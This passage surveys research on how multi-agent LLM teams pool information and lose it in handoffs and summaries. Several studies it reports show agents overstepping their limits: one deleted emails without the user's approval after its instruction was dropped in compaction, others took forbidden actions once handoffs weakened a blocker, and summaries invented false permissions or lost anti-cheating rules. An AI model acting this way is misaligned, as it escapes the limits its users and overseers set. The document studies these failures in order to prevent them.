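Sharing facts is not always enough. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) split 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents. Each agent held part of the data but had to submit the complete answer. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent had to collect results from the rest. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, data from every agent had to reach every other agent.

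DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested, all from 2025, succeeded 62% of the time on the easiest tasks and 12% on the hardest. With 50 or more agents, it never completed the hardest tasks. Some of the difficulty comes from dividing the data between agents. On the hardest tasks at the smallest size, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time when one agent had all the data and 41% when two agents had half each.

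The researchers examined about 300 runs in detail, half of which succeeded. In 37.2% of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. In 29.9% they failed to agree on one answer, and in 28.6% they received all the data but miscalculated. Many runs had more than one of these faults. If every run with a fault failed, early submission occurred in about three quarters of the failures. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted after hearing from only 28 of them and answered 208 instead of 114.

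Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents in Silo-Bench communicate well but cannot combine what they learn, partly because many wrong answers were nearly right. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on the easiest tasks when near misses counted and 62% when only exact answers did. This is weak evidence, because an agent that never received one small number could also come close to the right total. Agents also often submitted early, which suggests that many did not have all the data. Silo-Bench requires a correct answer from every agent, but a research team needs only one correct report, so the results look worse than they would in research.

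### Failing to find a fact and failing to share it

HiddenBench gives each agent its private fact in a sentence. A real preparation agent would have to notice the contamination in a long log before it could report it. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separate the problem of noticing a fact from that of sharing it. They built decision problems from real documents, including contracts, company filings, medical records, biomedical papers and software code. For each problem, they identified the smallest set of facts that supports the right decision, so that removing any one of them leaves the decision unsupported.

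They then compared one agent that received all the facts, several agents that received one fact each, and the same agents given documents containing those facts. Across eight models, splitting the facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. Making the agents find the facts in the documents lowered it by another 19.9 points. The problems based on biomedical papers are the closest to scientific research, but even these are answered from existing evidence, without experiments.

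Both failures can occur in the contamination example. The preparation agent may fail to find the relevant fact because it never connects the log entry with the experiment. A better search tool would help with this. Or the agent may know that the batch is bad but fail to share this, mentioning only that mixing is complete. In that case, a required question about known faults would help.

Searching can also distract the team. In a separate experiment on tax cases, Park and colleagues gave long documents to agents that held no relevant facts, and 21% of the team's decisions were correct. This rose to 69% when the researchers deleted those agents' messages and asked for a new decision. An agent with nothing useful to add can therefore hide or contradict facts that other agents have shared correctly.

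A message can also leave out information that later agents need and cannot recover from a summary. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking a delivery. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that they match. Exchanging these estimates gives them no new information, but exchanging the connector types shows whether the delivery matches the order. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' probability estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the product details gave 60. In the battery study, the preparation agent should likewise report that water entered batch 7, rather than its opinion that the materials are probably fine.

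### Asking explicit questions

Questions help an agent choose what to share. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had a repair manual with 16 or 64 entries, and the other knew which error code had appeared. Each could send only a short message. The team was right in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual sent as many entries as would fit, and in all 100 when the other agent asked about the code first. The two models that achieved this were small versions of Qwen3.5.

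The agent didn't need to ask questions when the manual holder used a compact code to fit the whole manual into one message. Asking failed when the question was incomplete. The small model Gemma-4-E4B left the error code out of its question in 32 of 50 cases, and its teams did slightly worse with questions than without.

Another weakness of specific questions is that the agent asking may not know what to ask about. The analysis agent could ask the preparation agent for the salt concentration in batch 7, receive a correct answer, and never hear about the water. Park and colleagues saw this in problems based on company filings. When one agent held most of the relevant facts, a coordinator's narrow questions drew out only some of them. Letting every agent speak about the whole problem worked better. Much of the disadvantage disappeared when the researchers labelled the topics of an agent's evidence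 and told the agent to report on each one.

Li and colleagues tested a broader kind of request in HiddenBench. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the analysis agent said that the salt seemed harmful, a similar instruction would require the preparation agent to look for a reason to doubt this. That would give it a reason to mention the water, even if no agent suspected the water.

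### Writing down the combined state

Agents can also write one statement of what they jointly know. In Sun and colleagues' study, whether pairs did this was the best single predictor of the size of the collaboration tax. But a prompt with four instructions recovered 38% of the tax, and removing the instruction to write a combined statement only reduced this to 36%, whereas removing the instruction to recalculate the answer reduced it to 10%. The margins of error are wide, but the results suggest that a combined statement helps mainly when another agent checks it.

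Park and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they added correct statements to the record of a discussion. The statements combined facts from the agents' messages without giving the final answer. Success rose by 15 and 18 percentage points when two Qwen3 models made the final decision, and by 6 and 8 points when GPT-5.5 made it. A stronger model seems better at combining the facts by itself.

A team of agents can make a correct decision even when its shared information is wrong. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, gave agents medical and disaster-response problems in which one agent held false evidence. On average, teams answered the immediate question correctly 64.7% of the time, but scored 43.1% for the accuracy of their shared information. The question often did not depend on the false facts, so the errors went unnoticed. When the researchers later used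 the flawed information to write broader clinical plans, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with plans based on correct information.

The proposed remedy, ReGround, compares conflicting evidence, identifies the unreliable agent, checks each shared fact and then writes a new combined state. Compared with ordinary discussion, it improved the accuracy of the shared information by 83% on average and the accuracy of answers by 18%. Its design suits the main test, in which exactly one agent is unreliable, but in real teams the number of unreliable agents is unknown.

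### Controlling the conversation

A separate program can decide which agent should speak and what it should do. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller for hidden-profile tasks. After every message, each agent estimates the probability of each answer, and the controller measures how uncertain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also checks whether the last message added anything new and whether the group is becoming confident without evidence. It can then ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or ask the agent that has spoken least to reveal a new fact or contribute evidence.

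Before choosing the next step, Consilience can try each option in a separate copy of the conversation and measure how much that option improves the discussion. It uses earlier discussions to set a limit on how far a choice may fall short of the best option. The resulting statistical guarantee applies to the choice of the next step, not to whether the final answer is right. Trying several versions of each step also uses more computing than ordinary discussion.

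On HiddenBench, Consilience averaged 83% accuracy across 12 models when it used simple fixed rules to choose the next step. Agents that took turns scored 26%, and agents that were shown all the facts but didn't discuss them scored about 70%. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the published scores seem to be based on 45 tasks for Consilience and 65 for the alternatives. Even if Consilience had failed all 20 missing tasks, it would have scored about 57%. On travel-planning problems that Babu and colleagues generated themselves, the gain was smaller, from 50% to 65%.

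In the battery study, a controller of this kind would probably call on the preparation agent, because that agent had said little about the results. The controller could still only draw out a fact that the agent recognised as relevant. HiddenBench gives each agent a short list of facts, so it doesn't show how well Consilience would work with a year of laboratory logs.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

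The gap shrinks in stronger models when agents know their partner has information they need. In the collaboration tax study, GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone, and two copies of it seem to have scored 0.932 together. Pairing GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano gave scores between 0.71 and 0.76, so one weak member can remove much of this advantage.

Results from hidden-profile tests are less encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, at 67%, but versions of GPT-5 did little better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Babu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. With full information, the largest scored 83% and the smallest 36%. After ordinary discussion, they scored 28% and 19%, so the gap between the two conditions widened as the models improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro,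 a 2026 model, still had a large gap, scoring 95% with full information and 43% after ordinary discussion. Better organisation closed this gap; with Consilience's fixed rules, the model answered every task correctly.

The two sets of results differ partly because Sun and colleagues tell each agent that its partner sees a different part of the puzzle, while agents in HiddenBench get no such warning. Stronger models may be better at asking for information they know exists, but not much better at suspecting that other agents have information they lack. A warning alone is not enough, at least for older models. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy on three tasks reached only 37%, about half the model's accuracy when it had all the facts. The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger ones have appeared since.

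## What is lost when work is handed over

A handoff can damage work in three ways. The writer can omit a fact. For example, the search agent's summary leaves out the temperature at which the salt works. The writer can also weaken a fact, for example by turning a ban on using some data into a comment on their quality. Finally, the writer can leave out observations that would reveal a pattern, because no agent has recognised the pattern yet.

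A single agent faces the same problem when its context window fills up. It usually writes a summary, discards the history and continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. Much of the evidence on handoffs comes from compaction, and it should largely apply to teams, because in both cases the work continues from a summary.

### Facts and rules that the summary omits

Summaries tend to lose exact values and exceptions first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) gives the example of erlotinib, a cancer drug. A summary may keep the fact that the drug inhibits several related enzymes but drop the concentration needed to inhibit each one. Without those numbers, an agent planning an experiment cannot tell which enzymes the drug inhibits well.

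Instructions can also be lost when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction.

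The researchers also planted instructions at the start of records of web research, each about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long. On average, the summaries kept 5% of these instructions. The best remedy was to have a small model copy each user instruction into a separate list and attach the list to the summary. The lists contained 95% of the instructions.

Most of the models in that study were small. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long tasks, including a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary replaced the previous one, so a rule that had been dropped could not be recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

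In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Yet task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same no matter how early summarizing began. Salle and colleagues argue that scores held steady because the agents' code and results remain on disk, where the agents can reread them. But a rule about how to work may exist only in the discarded conversation.

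An agent can also hand over nothing. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied a system that diagnoses computer faults. Of 554 worker agents, 98 passed nothing on, which looked the same as if they had searched and found nothing. In the battery study, a search agent that runs out of time should therefore report that its search was incomplete.

### Rules that no longer control what agents do

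A summary can mention a problem and still lead the next agent to ignore it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. In one of their examples, a coding agent's instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files".

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies constraint drift in blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action. (This is a different group from the one that measured the collaboration tax.) The paper describes a blocker by four fields. Suppose the experiment agent in the battery study finds that Tuesday's calibration of the charging rig's current sensor is about 2% off.

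| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | The action that is forbidden for now | Do not calculate battery capacity with Tuesday's calibration |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Repeat the calibration |
| Responsible authority | Who can settle the matter | The laboratory technician |
| Fallback | What agents may do in the meantime | Check the raw readings for gaps |

The warning then passes through two summaries, one by the experiment agent and one by the orchestrator.

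| Step | Weakened | Preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment agent's summary | The tests are finished. Tuesday's calibration was about 2% off and should ideally be repeated. | The tests are finished. Do not calculate capacity with Tuesday's calibration until the technician has repeated it. Until then, only check the raw readings for gaps. |
| Orchestrator's summary | Calculate capacity from the finished tests. The calibration uncertainty is about 2%. | Check the raw readings for gaps. Do not calculate capacity yet: the technician must first repeat Tuesday's calibration. |
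| Analysis agent's action | Calculates capacity and mentions the 2% in a footnote | Checks the readings and waits |

The first weakened summary turns the prerequisite into a suggestion and drops the other three fields. The second turns a fault into an ordinary margin of error. Both give the 2% correctly, so someone who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong. But if the team tested the cells without salt before Tuesday and the cells with salt afterwards, the faulty calibration could be mistaken for an effect of the salt.

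Once the technician has repeated the calibration, the next summary should lift the blocker and give the reason.

### Experiments on weakened blockers

In each of Sun and colleagues' 1,296 trials, a reviewing agent correctly identified a blocker, such as missing approval to share a document. A model then wrote a handoff, and a separate agent chose an action from it without seeing the original policy. The researchers called a blocker "deactivated" if the handoff weakened or lost it, so that the action no longer clearly depended on resolving it.

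| Type of handoff | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the blocker unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarises the work several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fits the blocker into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cites an earlier approval as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |
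| Summarises the work but keeps a fixed format for the blocker | 27.8% | 0% |

The researchers deliberately created each kind of pressure and simulated the repeated summaries within a single model response, so these percentages do not show how often blockers weaken in ordinary work. Results varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 58% of trials when it reasoned before answering.

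The researchers then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two agents. Without repairs, the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time and recognised the blocker 6.2% of the time. Restoring all four fields reduced forbidden actions to 0% and raised recognition to 99.2%.

The stop status mattered most. When the researchers restored every field except the stop status, agents still chose a forbidden action 7% of the time, and fewer than half recognised the blocker. When any one of the other fields was left out instead, agents chose no forbidden actions. In a related test, adding only the prerequisite reduced forbidden actions only slightly, from 81% to 73%. In the battery study, "the calibration needs repeating" is therefore a much weaker warning than "do not use this calibration". The other fields are useful because without them the team would not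 know how to lift the ban.

All of these were invented office tasks with a short list of possible actions, and the researchers told the acting agents to treat the handoff as authoritative. An agent that could look up the original policy, or had reason to doubt the summary, might do better.

### Safe actions after a damaged handoff

Sun and colleagues also left the 64 handoffs unchanged but told the acting agents to check for authorisation. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and to 0% with stricter instructions. Yet 95% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker, which a test of the final action alone would have missed.

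The damage matters because other agents may use the same handoff. In the battery study, the analysis agent might notice the calibration problem and stop, while the writing agent copies preliminary capacity figures from the same summary into the report. A team can catch this by comparing each summary with its source before anyone acts on it. *AI for Auto-Research* similarly recommends verification at every handoff between research stages.

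### Summaries that add certainty or permission

Some summaries contain permissions or restrictions that never existed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) found an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries by two small open models, and a false permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. In one case, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval.

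False permissions are rare but can be harmful. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. The effect was weaker in a later set, where unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Laboratory notes carry a similar risk because they mix observations, doubts and decisions. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite errors. In "uncertainty laundering", a scientist's doubt about a reading becomes a firm instruction to discard it. In "directive loss", a firm instruction to remove invalid data becomes an opinion. The paper's system labels each statement as a fact, a judgement or a suggestion, and keeps the label with the original wording. It was the only one of seven setups to avoid both errors, but the comparison covered only three laboratory sessions.

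### Patterns that no agent has recognised

Even a summary that includes every known fact and rule leaves out what nobody has worked out yet. Suppose battery cells fail early only if they rest for more than a day before their first charge. An experiment agent sees one cell fail and reports the failure but not the resting time, which seems irrelevant. The next agent does the same with another cell. Their combined observations might reveal the pattern, but neither summary includes the resting time.

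*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this kind of loss in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It has to discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings, and that pressing one button leaves it only three moves to complete an operation. Each attempt, called a life, earns up to five marks. The layout changes between lives but the rules stay the same, so an agent benefits from learning the rules rather than memorising moves.

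The rules of each world fit in 300 characters, or about 50 words. Agents given the rules almost always succeeded, while agents without them usually failed within one life. Liu compared a single agent, which played eight lives and remembered them all, with a chain of eight agents, which each played one life and passed on a note of up to 300 characters.

All six models learned less as a chain of agents than as a single agent. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent averaged 4.41 marks over the last four lives and the chain averaged 3.77. The chain lost 19% to 48% of the single agent's gain from experience, depending on the model. With four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, and with the other two, about as well as it had after two and a half to three lives.

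Two further arrangements show where the loss comes from. In one, each agent still received a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, each agent received the complete record and no note. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores on the ten worlds where it lost most.

| Arrangement | What the next agent receives | What the writer of the note can read | Average marks |
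|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Notes from the record | 300-character note | All earlier lives | 3.47 |
| Record without notes | Record of all earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own memory of all earlier lives | No note | 4.24 |

The total loss is the difference between the single agent and the ordinary chain, and it splits into three parts:

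4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

New agents with the full record did as well as the agent that had played every life. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks. Compressing it repeatedly, with each note based on the previous one, lowered the score by another 1.82 marks.

On each model's ten worst worlds, writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because the ordinary chain may have been unlucky in some of those worlds. Across all 56 worlds, the method recovered about 61% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol.

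Liu's explanation is that a note contains only what its writer has understood. An observation from the second life may make sense only after the fifth, and by then the ordinary chain has lost it. The results fit this account. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, and about one mark in worlds that the single agent solved after the fourth life or not at all. In a set of mostly difficult worlds, notes based on the full record contained 47% of the rules, compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

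Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not make up for the missing record. The chain scored 1.57 marks with this instruction, slightly below the ordinary chain. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the ordinary chain's score to 3.83, so much of the measured loss depends on the 300-character limit. Handoffs in real projects are usually longer, but there is also far more to pass on.

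### Writing summaries from the record

Liu recommends keeping the full record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Some teams go further and let all their agents consult a shared record. Either way, an agent may not be able to read the whole record. The record of eight short lives fits easily into a context window, but a year of laboratory logs may not.

Other evidence suggests that repeated rewriting is harmful. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve. The model wrote lessons for itself from the correct solutions. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once. When it rewrote them after each puzzle, its score fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

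Scores also declined for newer models that controlled their own memory, but not always below where they started. Over 400 steps, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. These memories held general lessons for later puzzles, so the results are only a rough guide to handoffs within one project.

Saving the record helps only if an agent reads it at the right time. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary, but this did not improve scores on any of their three benchmarks. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to do worse with the file, scoring 0.24 instead of 0.38, though the test covered only three papers. The result probably differs from Liu's partly because Liu gave the record to the writer of the summary,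 whereas these agents had to decide for themselves to open the file. They could also recover much of their progress from their own code.

### Taking over unfinished work

The effects are smaller when the next agent can reconstruct what it needs. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points during 75 software repairs. Another agent continued from the same code and the original task description. Some successors also received a complete log of the earlier work, free-form notes or structured notes. The table shows how often the successors finished with working code.

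| Successor | Code only | Complete log | Free-form notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The complete log improved the success rate for all three models. The gains from notes were clear only for Devstral and could be due to chance for the other two. The log and notes saved work more consistently than they improved success rates, reducing the median number of actions and tool results by 20% to 59%. Without them, successors had to inspect files again, repeat tests and work out why the first agent had made its changes.

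In about a third of the cases, the first agent had already fixed the problem, so its successor only had to avoid breaking the code. When the repair was unfinished, successors given only the code completed it 14% to 24% of the time. The best type of handoff for each model raised this to between 24% and 28%.

KC and Budathoki also told the successors to check the notes before relying on them, whereas Sun and colleagues told their agents to trust the handoff. Checking is easier in software, where an agent can rerun a test within minutes. A successor in the battery study could recalculate a capacity curve from saved readings, but if nobody had recorded how long the cells rested before their first charge, it would have to repeat the experiment.

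## One agent or several

Every handoff between agents risks losing information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove that under ideal conditions a single agent that does all the work is at least as reliable as a team. Real agents do not always meet those conditions, which explains much of the disagreement about whether teams help.

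### The argument for a single agent

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, such as whether the salt lengthens battery life. Let C be the full context, which contains everything the agents know between them, and let M be the messages that reach the agent giving the final answer.

Agents write their messages from the information they have, so M is a function of C. The search agent, for example, can summarise only the papers it has read.

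The next step is a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Processing information cannot add information about the answer:

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

I(Y;C) is the mutual information between the answer Y and the full context C, which measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. If the salt is equally likely to work or not, the uncertainty is one bit, and papers that settle the question supply the whole bit. A summary of those papers can never supply more, and it supplies less if it leaves out a temperature that matters.

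An agent with C can always match an agent with M, because it could write the same messages to itself and answer from them in the same way. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

The proof concerns the best possible use of information. It applies to real agents only if the single agent makes full use of a long context and all the information can be gathered in one place. A practical test must also give the single agent and the multi-agent system the same budget.

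### Comparisons at equal budget

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They gave a single agent and five team designs the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. The models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families, all released in 2025.

With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% accuracy and the teams averaged between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent reached 42.6%, and three of the five teams came within a percentage point of it. With only 100 tokens, most of the teams did better than the single agent, but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

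The sequential design, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each agent passes its result to the next, had the clearest disadvantage at large budgets. On 1,175 questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many candidates, such as people and places, but often drifted away from the question, while the single agent stayed closer to it.

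These results are stronger evidence for a tie than for a single-agent win. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) argues in *PACE* that the sequential design is really one agent thinking in stages. Without that design, the teams' average result in Tran and Kiela's data rises from 0.7 points below the single agent to 0.2 points above.

Many other studies report large gains for teams, often because they compare a team with one attempt by one agent. It is fairer to have the single model answer the question several times independently and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates the difference with results from Choi and colleagues (2025). Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, one attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The vote used the answers the agents gave before debating, so it also took less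 computation.

Even five answers are too few for a comparison at equal cost, because the agents in a debate speak several times and read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as much as this many separate answers:

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here r is the model's output as a share of all the tokens used for one separate answer, including the question. With r = 0.2, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 8 = 23 separate answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. The debate scored 56.7% on a test of general knowledge, while a vote using the same number of tokens would have scored an estimated 58.1%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

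Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies. On average, teams scored 4.2 points below single models that had several attempts or a matched budget. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could vote among several answers. The average is a poor estimate of how often teams help, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems.

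### When the context gets too long

A single agent may have all the facts and still use them badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. The single agent still beat the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team did clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences hurt both, but the single agent stayed ahead.

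Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, studied what happens as an agent's own work accumulates, which resembles a long research record more closely than random damage does. They define the attention tax as the extra errors an agent makes because its context has grown, and the handoff tax as the extra errors it makes because it starts from a summary. Splitting the work reduces errors when it avoids more attention tax than it adds in handoff tax.

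They tested an agent on keeping the balance of a ledger. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier amount and gave only its reference number, so the agent had to remember the amount or look back for it. The small open model gpt-oss-20b made errors in 2.7% of steps when its context was under 2,000 tokens, and in 71% when over 36,000. The researchers compared this single agent with a chain of agents, each handling five transactions and writing a note for the next. The table shows how often the single agent and the chain reached the correct final balance on the same 100 ledgers.

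| Transactions in the ledger | One agent | Chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen also measured the two taxes separately and used them to predict, correctly, that the chain would win at all three lengths. They estimated that it would start to win at about 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27, but did not test ledgers shorter than 20. The agents had the same token limit for each transaction, but the notes did not count toward it, so the chain used twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers. On the longest, both used about the same number.

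A simplified version of their model shows where such a crossover comes from. They measure loss as −ln(probability of success), so the losses from successive steps add up. In their illustration, a handoff adds a loss of 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2%. Having the note in context adds 0.0015, and each transaction raises the loss on every later one by 0.002. A chain that hands over after every transaction then beats a single agent when the number of transactions exceeds

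2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

How much a long context harms a model's performance depends on which errors are counted. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The rate of wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6%. But as the text grew longer, the model more often failed to follow an instruction at the top of its context to put the answer on a separate line. It omitted the line in none of the shortest cases and in 25.5% of the longest. An agent with a long laboratory record might similarly keep calculating correctly but stop following a rule given at the start of the project.

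A single agent can also escape a long context by compacting it, which Anchan and Sen treat as another form of splitting. The benefit of splitting should shrink with models that handle long contexts better than gpt-oss-20b, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

### When the information is in different places

The data processing argument assumes that one agent could have all the team's information. This may be false if, for example, two hospitals cannot share patient records, or if each agent controls a different instrument. Messages from the other agents can then give the final agent information it could not have had alone.

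Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a related limit. Agents cannot learn more about the answer by discussing their private information if it adds nothing relevant to what they all share. Private facts that add nothing individually may still matter in combination, like the two connector types in Chu and Shen's delivery example.

Agents with useful private facts often fail to pool them, as HiddenBench showed. In a similar test that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran with Llama 3.1 8B, agents that each saw part of the evidence were right 1.0% of the time when they voted and 18.2% when they debated, using about the same amount of compute. Both methods did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have been right 25% of the time. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. When one agent can read all the evidence, giving it all to that agent is usually better than having several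 agents discuss parts of it.

### How many findings reach the final answer

The proof shows that extra agents can lose information, but not how much. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, estimates how many findings survive until the final answer, which He calls the yield:

yield = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

N is the number of findings and k is the number of tiers. A single agent has one tier, and an orchestrator with subagents has two. C, which earlier stood for the context, is now the share of findings that survive one summary when no other findings compete with them. μ is the chance that a subagent does what its instructions intended, and δ describes how quickly findings crowd each other out.

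He estimated these values from records of existing systems:

- C = 0.571, because when a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn about 57% of the time.
- μ = 0.939, because about one set of instructions in sixteen led to misaligned work. This estimate uses 1,012 runs from the MAST collection.
- δ = 0.34, from 600 research runs in which agents were less likely to use any one source when they had found many others.

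With 100 findings, N^(1−δ) is 100^0.66, or about 20.9. A single agent keeps 0.571 × 20.9 = 11.9 findings. An orchestrator with ten subagents that each summarise ten findings keeps 0.571² × 0.939 × 20.9 = 6.4.

The ratio between these results, 54%, is more trustworthy than the results themselves because N and δ cancel out of it. He measured two values of δ, 0.34 for whether an agent ever uses a source and 0.13 for whether it mentions one immediately after a search. The lower value would give about 31 findings for the single agent and 17 for the team, but the ratio would not change.

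Even the ratio may make teams look worse than they are. He counts every search result an agent ignores as a loss, including useless ones. The model also assumes that an orchestrator is as likely to drop a subagent's whole report as a single search result, and that a misunderstood instruction produces nothing of value.

In the same model, adding tiers also makes errors in the main context less likely. An error in a subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, unless its summary repeats the error, but an error in the main context can affect everything that follows. If each item entering the main context has a probability ε of being wrong, the main context stays free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)). The single agent takes in all 100 findings, while the orchestrator takes in ten summaries. The table assumes that ε is 2%.

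| Arrangement | Findings that survive | Chance of an error-free main context | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| Three tiers | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

By this measure, two tiers are best for 100 findings. He calculates that three are best for 10,000, so even very large tasks need few tiers.

This result relies on two generous assumptions. The first is that any error in the main context causes total failure, which He acknowledges is too harsh. The second is that a summary of ten findings has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. The extra tier therefore gives protection only if subagents filter out some of their mistakes as they summarise.

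Extra tiers can also save money, because a single agent rereads a growing context at every step. He estimates that for tasks with more than about 400 findings, a two-tier team delivers more findings than a single agent at the same cost.

### Which tasks teams do better

The scaling study by Kim and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the task. It first appeared in December 2025, and a later version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model and a benchmark with either a single agent or one of four team topologies. The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

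| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
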